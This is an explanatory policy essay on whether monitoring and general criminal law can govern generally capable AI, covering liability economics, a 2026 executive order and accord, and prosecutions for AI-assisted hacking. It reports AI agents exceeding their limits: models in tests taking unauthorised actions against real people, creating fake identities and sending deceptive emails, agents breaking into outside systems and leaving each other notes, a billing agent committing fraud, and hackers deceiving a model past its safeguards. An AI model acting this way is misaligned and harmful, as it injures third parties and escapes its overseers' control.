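# Whether monitoring and general criminal law are enough to govern generally capable AI

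## Monitoring, prosecution and the tests of an adequate regime

The United States federal government oversees the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems by monitoring the companies that build them and prosecuting the people who misuse them. Under an executive order and an accord from 2026, companies can choose whether to give the government access to new models. Prosecutors rely on criminal laws that mostly predate these systems. Critics say this is not enough for systems that can do most kinds of computer work and act on their own. Defenders reply that existing law already covers the harm, and that rules written now would probably be the wrong ones.

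### Why breadth and independence matter to law

A generally capable AI system can perform so many kinds of tasks that nobody can list its uses and harms in advance. Laws usually call the underlying model "general-purpose" or "frontier". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also defines general-purpose AI by the variety of tasks it can perform. The report surveys the evidence and had advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies.

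Much safety law developed around known uses. An inspector can check a brake because its purpose is known. A model that drafts contracts may also be able to write malicious software or explain a laboratory procedure, and an agency that supervises banks or hospitals sees only the uses within its own sector.

Many of these systems also work as AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps, using tools and computers, with little human direction. An agent may therefore take a harmful step that no person chose. This creates a difficulty for criminal law, because most crimes require a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*), such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness.

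In an example from a legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, a struggling hospital hands its billing to an AI agent. Staff program the agent to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. Some months later it begins to assign false billing codes, and the government overpays. Health care fraud is a felony punishable by up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who commits it "knowingly and willfully". Nobody at the hospital meets that standard, since the managers were careless at worst. The hospital itself is also hard to convict, because a company's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. According to the analysis, civil suits will probably fill part of the gap, and legislatures or juries will probably close more of it in time.

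### The argument in steps

Oversight of AI now consists of monitoring and punishment. Monitoring means watching developers (the companies that train the models, not those that use them) through disclosure, incident reports, testing or government access, without the power to require changes. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

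Officials who can only monitor AI can learn that a model is dangerous and still have no way to hold it back. If the developer goes ahead, all that remains is punishment after the harm. The threat of punishment can deter harm beforehand only if someone could be found guilty and knows it. Under general criminal law, meaning offences that apply to everyone and were not written for AI, that person could be a fraudster who uses a chatbot, or a hacker who uses one to break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. But there may be nobody to convict when agents do something that no one ordered, as in the break-ins of 2026. Critics conclude that such cases call for a compulsory requirement, meaning a legal duty backed by a penalty or by a power to stop the activity.

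The argument is good but not conclusive. Monitoring can have some effect even without formal authority. Once officials have told a developer that its model is dangerous, the developer can no longer plead ignorance, and the warning may give a prosecutor evidence of recklessness that would otherwise be missing. Victims can also sue for money, and many civil claims require only carelessness. The comparison should therefore be between rules that apply before harm and all liability after it, both criminal and civil.

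### Shavell's four factors

Rules that apply before harm occurs vary in strength. A law may require pre-release evaluation, meaning tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the developer offers a model to others. A stricter law may require prior approval, or licensing, under which nobody may train or release a model until a public authority permits it. Both kinds of rule need a trigger, the condition that brings the requirement into force, such as the computing power used in training, an ability found in tests, or an incident.

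Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) set out the standard economic comparison between liability and safety regulation. It named four factors that decide which works better: whether the regulator or the injurer knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the party that creates the risk, so it tends to be the better approach when that party knows more about the risk than a regulator does. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) shows that if a regulator cannot tell one firm's risk from another's, its best single standard suits the firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. AI developers surely know more about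 their own models than any agency does, but their advantage has limits. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities too. An office that receives incident reports from every developer may also learn of a danger common to all of them before any one company does. Shavell extends the model to the case where only the regulator knows one part of the risk, and rules can then correct for firms that underestimate it.

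Inability to pay supports the opposite conclusion. Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" when its assets would not cover the harm. Shavell and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, both observe that even a large company can do more damage than it could ever pay for.

An injurer may also escape suit altogether. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, which could happen if an agent attacks from rented servers, or each may lose too little to bother suing, which could happen if millions of personal records leak. Economists' remedy is to raise damages to make up for the cases in which the injurer escapes. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets damages at h/q, where h is the harm and q is the chance that the injurer has to pay, so an injurer who pays only half the time would owe double the harm. The remedy works only if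 the injurer can pay the larger sum.

Liability costs nothing to run until harm occurs, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. Lawsuits, however, are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system consumes a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise puts the victims' share at roughly half. The same paper estimates that victims receive 85% under the federal vaccine-injury scheme, which pays claims without a tort suit.

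In 1984 Shavell concluded that society had broadly handled risk sensibly by leaving typical accidents to the courts and directly constraining serious hazards to health and the environment. Generally capable AI poses both kinds of risk. Courts seem suited to dealing with a botched contract or faulty code, but a rare disaster with thousands of victims and a bankrupt defendant seems better suited to regulation.

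### A worked example

A developer that can't pay for all the harm it might cause may have too little incentive to prevent it. Suppose that a developer's system has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, an expected cost to society of $1 billion a year. A safeguard that removes the danger costs $0.5 billion a year. But the developer has only $20 billion in assets, and its victims can collect no more than that, so its own expected loss is 1% of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion a year. It declines the safeguard because it would spend $0.5 billion to save $0.2 billion.

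The general form comes from Shavell's model of 1983. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm, y the firm's assets and q the chance of a suit. The best outcome for society is the x that minimises

x + p(x)h,

while the firm minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).

The two match only when a suit is certain and the assets cover the harm. If victims sue only half the time, the developer's expected loss drops to $0.1 billion. A firm with $50 billion would just break even on the safeguard, and a richer one would buy it, so the problem is less severe for the wealthiest companies. Higher damages would change nothing for the firm in the example, because victims would still collect only $20 billion even if a court awarded $1 trillion.

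The developer would need to face another $0.3 billion a year of expected loss, which at odds of 1% means having another $30 billion at stake if the accident happens. Fear for its reputation could supply that if its future business is worth more than $30 billion beyond the assets that victims could seize. But the two often overlap, because a judgment that takes the whole company also takes the value of its reputation, so that value can't be counted as an additional loss.

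Insurance could also close the gap. An insurer able to check for the safeguard would charge about $1 billion a year for full cover without it and almost nothing with it, so the developer would install it. The law would have to make the developer buy the policy because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains, a judgment-proof firm has no interest in insuring against losses it would never have to pay. Compulsory cover of more than $30 billion, on top of the firm's own $20 billion, would be enough to change the developer's decision. But if insurers could not observe the firm's precautions, the premium would be the same with or without the safeguard, and full cover would, as Shavell warns, weaken the incentive to take care. Insurers would also have to estimate that 1% without a record of past AI disasters.

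The threat of prison can deter executives regardless of their company's assets, and Shavell lists criminal liability among the responses to the judgment-proof problem. An executive willing to risk the firm's $20 billion might not risk ten years in prison. But the low odds of conviction weaken this deterrent. If the yearly chance of such a disaster were 1% and one in twenty led to an executive's conviction, the yearly risk of conviction would be one in 2,000. It would be lower still for harm done by an AI agent acting without anyone's orders.

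A law requiring the safeguard would avoid all of this. So would charging the developer the expected harm of $1 billion a year, which it could pay even though it could not pay for the harm itself. But an official would then have to get the numbers right. If the safeguard removed only a quarter of the danger, requiring it would prevent $0.25 billion of expected harm at a cost of $0.5 billion, wasting half the money.

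### The case for existing law

Defenders of the present approach point out that AI has never been outside the law. In the April 2023 *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, the heads of four federal bodies (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues) pledged to enforce existing law against companies that use automated systems. The privacy group EPIC, in *Key U.S. Enforcement Agencies Commit to Enforcement of Existing Laws* (2023), quotes their central claim that existing powers apply to new technologies "just as they apply to other practices". Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said in the FTC's press release, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The statement concerned bias, consumer protection and fair competition, fields in which a known company makes a decision about a customer or a worker. It did not deal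 with harm that an AI agent does without being told to. The absence of an exemption also does not mean that every harm is an offence.

Another argument for relying on general criminal law is that if nobody can list the uses of a generally capable system in advance, nobody can write a complete set of rules for it. A law against fraud does not require such a list, because it covers fraud by letter, telephone or AI agent without restricting harmless uses.

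Early rules could also do harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. A federal mistake would affect the whole country if Congress also overrode state law (preemption). Rules can also protect the companies they bind from competition. In the example, a law that admitted only developers with $50 billion in assets would remove the bad incentive but shut out almost every newcomer.

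The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer, however, argue that safety standards set in advance can encourage useful innovation if firms that comply face smaller penalties in court, or none. A company that knows what it must do has less to fear from an unpredictable verdict. Developers might therefore want some rules out of self-interest.

Governments can also combine regulation with liability. Shavell found that this is generally best when the threat of a suit is weakened but still real. The law then sets a minimum standard, lower than regulation alone would need, and liability pushes the more dangerous firms above it. Where the threat is very weak, because assets are tiny next to the harm or suits are unlikely, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on regulation. Much of the disagreement over AI is about which of these conditions holds, and the answer differs from one kind of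 harm to another.

### Five tests

One can apply these arguments to an actual law or incident by asking five questions. How much each question matters depends on the harm. For small and frequent harms, answerability and deterrence may be enough. For a harm that no compensation could make good, early knowledge and the power to act on it matter far more.

1. **Does anyone with authority learn of the danger in time?** The developer's own knowledge is not enough, and neither is a report that arrives once the damage is beyond repair.
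2. **Can anyone stop it?** This means a legal power to delay a release or halt a running system. A request that the developer may refuse does not count.
3. **Is someone answerable?** A court must be able to hold some person or company responsible, under criminal or civil law, even if an agent took the harmful step without orders.
4. **Does the penalty deter?** What matters is the loss that decision-makers expect, after allowing for the chance of escape and the limits of their assets, set against the cost of the precaution.
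5. **Do the rules cover unreleased systems?** A duty that begins at release leaves out models that a developer is still testing or uses only in-house. Negligence suits may not fill that gap, because, as Shavell notes, courts find it hard to bring research and development into the standard of care.

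## The 2026 executive order and accord: voluntary access and prosecution

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It lets federal agencies examine powerful new models if the developers agree, and it directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. An executive order instructs the government's own departments and cannot create a crime. This one also places no duty on developers.

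### What the order provides

Most of the order concerns defence against hackers. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. Under Section 2, agencies must harden federal networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The Treasury must also set up a clearinghouse through which companies can voluntarily help find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

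Section 3, which covers new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for testing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

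The trigger is thus a tested ability, which tracks danger more closely than the computing power used in training would. But it covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Keeping the tests secret avoids revealing to adversaries what worries the NSA, but it also means that a developer can't tell from public rules whether its model qualifies, and has to ask.

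The same section called for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government that question about models still under development. They could then give officials access to a covered model, with protection for trade secrets, for up to 30 days before its planned release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers could also help choose these partners, who would receive the model before the public. The developer sets the date of the release to partners, and use by its own staff doesn't count as that release.

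Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use section 3 to require a licence, but Congress could still pass a law requiring one, and section 5 leaves agencies the powers that other laws give them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the administration has used compulsion at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Federal officials can therefore sometimes block access to a model without relying on the order. But developers have little idea of what would prompt such case-by-case intervention, and the public has little assurance that it will happen when needed.

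Section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize" enforcement of the CFAA, the federal laws on identity fraud and wire fraud, and any other applicable criminal law. It covers people who use AI to enter or damage a computer without authorisation, who use it during such a break-in to further another crime, or who use AI agents to take data for an unlawful purpose. All of this was already criminal. The section gives these cases higher priority, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require a report on how many cases prosecutors bring. Its wording covers a person who puts an AI agent to work, but it adds nothing to address a break-in that nobody ordered.

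### From the May draft to the August framework

The White House had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with a voluntary review of up to 90 days. It called off the ceremony, reportedly after David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", warned the President about where voluntary review could lead. The version Trump signed in June cut the review period to 30 days, a change Politico called "the AI industry's latest victory" (quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). Google and Anthropic both welcomed the order, according to AFP (2026), which contrasts it with the Biden administration's 2023 order. The Biden order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

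The shorter review leaves testers less time to find abilities that appear only after long effort. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to reveal the risks. But a 90-day review would also delay access for hospitals and banks that could use a new model to find their own weaknesses.

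Officials had until 1 August to produce the framework. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources and press reports, which Nolan (2026) brings together in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those the developer keeps under its own control) if they are state of the art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers are to submit models as close to launch as possible, and officials from several agencies will run the review.

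Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. Yet a check before release matters most for these models, because a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. They also include the Chinese models that most worry officials in Washington, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though those companies seem unlikely to volunteer for an NSA test. Some American developers of open models fear that they could lose business by being left out, if customers come to prefer "government-approved" systems.

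Criticism came from opposite camps. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected to the secrecy: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, criticised a "de facto licensing regime" agreed behind closed doors. Both complaints could be right. The review is voluntary if a company can refuse it without consequence, but if refusing would lose the company the government's goodwill, the review works much like a licence, without published criteria or a right of appeal.

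Test results can also stay secret, because the order doesn't require American testers to publish what they find. Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open. Nolan reports that during cybersecurity tests in July, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute's researchers still do not fully understand why the models acted against real targets. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety filters, so the figures don't show how they behave for ordinary customers. But the tests show that government testers can find behaviour worth knowing about, and that testing needs its own safeguards.

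### The accord of 29 September

By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had got into outside systems. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to press reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

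The text fills one page, plus signatures, and Trump posted it on his social network. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
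2. **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** to assess whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

This goes further than the executive order in some respects. It covers biological and chemical dangers, and it starts while a model is still in training. But the reports go no higher than the company's board, and no official has to see them. The directors could halt a release, but they owe their duties to a company that profits from releasing models. Listed companies' accounts pass through similar layers of control, but the law requires the audit and a public regulator oversees the auditors.

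Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalty, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it may one day make sense to turn the four steps into law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

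A public promise can carry some legal weight even without a penalty of its own. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue businesses that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord might face a case. But the accord's phrase "robust internal controls" is so vague that a claim to have them could be proved false only in a flagrant case. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the bodies that would "nab" people who misuse AI but, as Duball noticed, left out the FTC.

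Five days later the FTC's chairman did get a role, leading a new "Super Intelligence Force" with the director of national intelligence, as *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported. Its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Neither the order nor the accord sets a penalty for a developer that doesn't report an incident.

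The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies met and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies also "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting by that date to review compliance.

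These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But an auditor may start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. Each company sets its own internal standards and hires its own auditor. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

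### The administration's case

Supporters of this approach can point to its speed. The accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, while Congress remained at an impasse. Speaker Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus on legislation was "elusive". If Congress had enacted those proposals, companies might now be paying to comply with rules for systems nobody uses any more. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that it leaves other governance questions open.

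Trump's argument is mostly about China. He describes a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place", and says of AI, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." On this view, each month an American model waits for approval gives Chinese models time to catch up. He also doubts that outsiders could review the models, since it is "very hard" for anyone to come in and understand such complex systems. Shavell makes the same point about the injurer's better knowledge.

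Trust also matters, because testers learn more from engineers who explain where a model is weak than from a company whose lawyers vet every answer. The order promises confidentiality for that reason, and the Congressional Research Service expects that companies which take part may get closer cooperation with defence and civilian agencies. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework lists government resources that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. A developer that wants to know whether its model could really help someone build a weapon therefore has good reason to ask the government.

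Officials may also have ways to get companies to keep a promise that can't be legally enforced. In March 2026 the administration secured a different pledge, on electricity for data centres. A senior official told E&E News, in *What to know about Trump's AI deal*, that companies would keep it because they need "lots of government approvals" to build, so "we're not worried about people going rogue". The same companies want permits, contracts and friendly treatment for their AI business.

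This is a serious case, but much of it concerns how long and detailed a review should be rather than whether companies should be free to refuse one. A 30-day test takes 30 days whether it is mandatory or voluntary. If the leading developers already submit their models, a law requiring them to do so would not delay them and would affect only a company that wanted to opt out. The order lets the NSA set the tests and the threshold and revise both as models improve. Congress could delegate in the same way, so the law would not have to go out of date. A statute would still have drawbacks that a voluntary arrangement avoids, such as disputes over definitions and perhaps less candour from engineers. Whether these drawbacks outweigh the benefit depends on how often the companies that most need testing would refuse it.

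Leverage over permits and contracts works only if officials are willing to use it. On the day of the accord Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". That promise would give developers little reason to fear losing a permit over a missed audit. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and that the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety.

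Some developers want more than the accord. Microsoft, which declined to sign it, argued in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) that government testing of the most advanced models should be mandatory before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Sacks, by contrast, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

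### How earlier promises fared

Developers had made similar promises in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* reports that they agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and self-replication, and to share information about risks. The commitments were non-binding and, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, applied only to future models more capable than those then available.

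At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents went further by promising to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", as Britain's technology secretary put it in a statement quoted by ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. The 2026 accord contains no such promise, but under the Seoul pledge each company would judge for itself what was sufficient.

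The companies acted on some of this. After signing the 2023 commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for joint work on safety. *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate* reports that a White House spokeswoman praised the leading companies' progress a year later. It also quotes Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, who thought that without comprehensive legislation, the most the government could do was demand that companies follow through.

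The events of 2026 are a harder test, and the results are mixed. OpenAI had signed in both 2023 and 2024. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed security warnings from their own staff months before its agents broke into other organisations' computers. If that account is right, people inside the company saw the danger, but its promises were not enough to make its leaders act on the warnings. Yet the day before the accord, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which no law required. Three companies also disclosed break-ins that embarrassed them. Voluntary restraint does happen, but a government cannot count on it when stopping would be expensive.

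In February 2026 Anthropic, which had emphasized safety more than most of its rivals, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Such commitments would be hard for any company to keep, because a developer that pauses alone loses customers and falls behind, and the public gains little if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model a few months later. A firmer promise from one company can't solve that problem, but a rule that bound them all would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing. It would not bind developers abroad, which is why the argument keeps returning to China. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out proposed principles for legislation alongside a list of Anthropic's voluntary actions. He wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

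### Models that stay inside the company

The voluntary review starts when a developer plans to release a model, but a model can do harm before then. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A government test a few weeks before launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

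The gap may be growing. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The report relies on what employees told journalists, so it is better evidence of worry inside the companies than of how dangerous the models are.

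Even so, it exposes a perverse effect of tying review to release. The more dangerous a model seems to its developer, the less likely the developer is to release it, and the less likely officials are to examine it. The 30-day clock would not start even if the company's staff and agents used the model every day to write software or build its successor, or if an outsider stole it.

The order does let a developer ask the NSA about a model still under development, but the August framework reportedly steers companies towards submitting models that are nearly ready to launch. The framework also reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the review, with the model held in a secure environment and every use logged. This limit is one of the framework's stronger safety measures, because it would restrain internal use for a month. But submission is voluntary, and a company that relies on its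 best model for research would lose much of that help while officials tested it, which gives developers a reason to submit late or not at all.

The best evidence that voluntary contact can reach unreleased models came in December. While testing such models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the government before the public, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). When the task force met the companies on 3 December, it repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Officials thus learned of a danger that notice of a release date would not have revealed. But the companies had every reason to report the weaknesses, which were in other people's systems and were an achievement to find.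 A developer whose own model had escaped its controls would have more to lose by reporting it.

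## Crimes that people commit with AI

Criminal law works best against people who use AI to do harm intentionally, because they have the intent the law requires and their conduct is usually already an offence, such as hacking or fraud. The June order tells prosecutors to prioritize such cases. How much prosecutors can achieve depends mainly on whether the authorities can find and arrest the offender.

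### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers, to break into organisations' computers. The company blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

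The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack and decided which data to take. In one sequence the agent worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. The small human share would not prevent a conviction, because someone who picks a victim and approves the break-in intends it.

The operators lied to the model about their purpose, which hid the campaign until Anthropic detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, alerted affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its report mentions no arrests or charges.

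Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* notes that outside researchers have questioned how well the campaign worked, because Claude invented some of the data and credentials it was supposed to have stolen. Anthropic reports the same problem. The attribution to China and the 80 to 90% figure rest on Anthropic's own analysis, and some experts thought the company should have shared more detail.

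A company disrupted this campaign by closing accounts. American prosecutors could charge the operators under the CFAA but would probably never get them into court, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China and a government that sponsors hackers has little reason to hand them over. An indictment could still put the evidence on record, support sanctions and make foreign travel risky for the accused, but it would do less to the organisation behind them. Just Security describes China's state-affiliated hacking groups as essentially businesses, which attack widely and sell what they steal to government and commercial customers. A business can replace staff who are afraid to travel.

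### Offenders within reach

Prosecutors do much better when offenders live in a country that will arrest them. According to the Department of Justice, Romanian authorities arrested Catalin Dragomir in November 2024 for selling access to an Oregon state office's network and to other victims' computers, and extradited him two months later. He received 56 months in prison. Connor Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that compromised more than 165 organisations, and was in custody six months after the breaches began. Both were conventional hacking cases, but using an AI agent would not have given either man a defence. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, concludes that AI leaves the analysis of a user's own guilt essentially unchanged.

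Federal prosecutors needed no new statute to charge a man who made money by having bots stream thousands of AI-created songs. They charged him with fraud, and in March 2026 he pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million, according to Law360's *Man Pleads Guilty In $10M AI Music Service Theft Scheme Case* (2026). He had used AI to produce enough songs to make the scheme profitable.

AI played a smaller part in the hacking of Disney. Ryan Kramer used a doctored AI art tool as bait to get into a Disney employee's accounts. Hoodline (2026) reports that he took about 1.1 terabytes of company data and posted it online with some of the employee's bank and medical records. 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* reported that he agreed to plead guilty to two felonies. He received a federal prison sentence in May 2026. The intrusion was ordinary hacking,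 so the case is weak evidence about crimes in which AI does the work.

A breach in Mexico is closer to that kind of crime. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a small group of people used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to get into nine government agencies, according to security researchers cited in Live Science's "Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records". People like these have reason to fear prison if police can identify them. But the campaign lasted two and a half months even though both models ran on their developers' own systems, which shows that being able to monitor users does not guarantee that a company will notice a crime in time.

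### When a developer shares the guilt

A person who helps with a crime can be as guilty as the one who commits it. For aiding and abetting, prosecutors generally have to prove that the helper took some active step to further the crime and wanted it to succeed. For conspiracy, they have to prove that the defendant agreed with others to break the law and intended that someone do so. A developer that sells the same chatbot to everyone usually meets neither test, even if it knows that some customers will use it to commit crimes. Without these requirements, telephone companies and carmakers would be accomplices to many crimes.

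Just Security compares a prosecution that succeeded with one that failed. Staff at Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution, edited the advertisements to disguise what they offered and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own checks. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx, the delivery company, allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as any other customer. The government dropped the case four days into the trial. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 civil case, the Supreme Court likewise held that a platform does not aid terrorism merely by providing a general service that terrorists also use.

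A developer would resemble Backpage more closely if it altered a model to make criminal uses easier, taught customers to evade its safeguards or sought out criminals as customers. Anthropic's conduct in the espionage case was nearly the opposite, since the hackers deceived its model and the company cut off their access.

A developer could also commit a crime through recklessness, without intending to help anyone else commit one. Recklessness is also hard to prove. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, arguing that executives knew of the defect and chose to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but did not charge the company. In *People v. Knoller*, by contrast, a California jury convicted a woman of murder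 after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents, and the state's Supreme Court held that it was enough that she was aware she was endangering life.

By analogy, Just Security suggests that a developer might face charges if it received repeated, credible warnings that its model was contributing to a specific and imminent harm and still refused to adopt feasible safeguards. Government testing could produce such warnings. General awareness that chatbots can be misused would not be enough.

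### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

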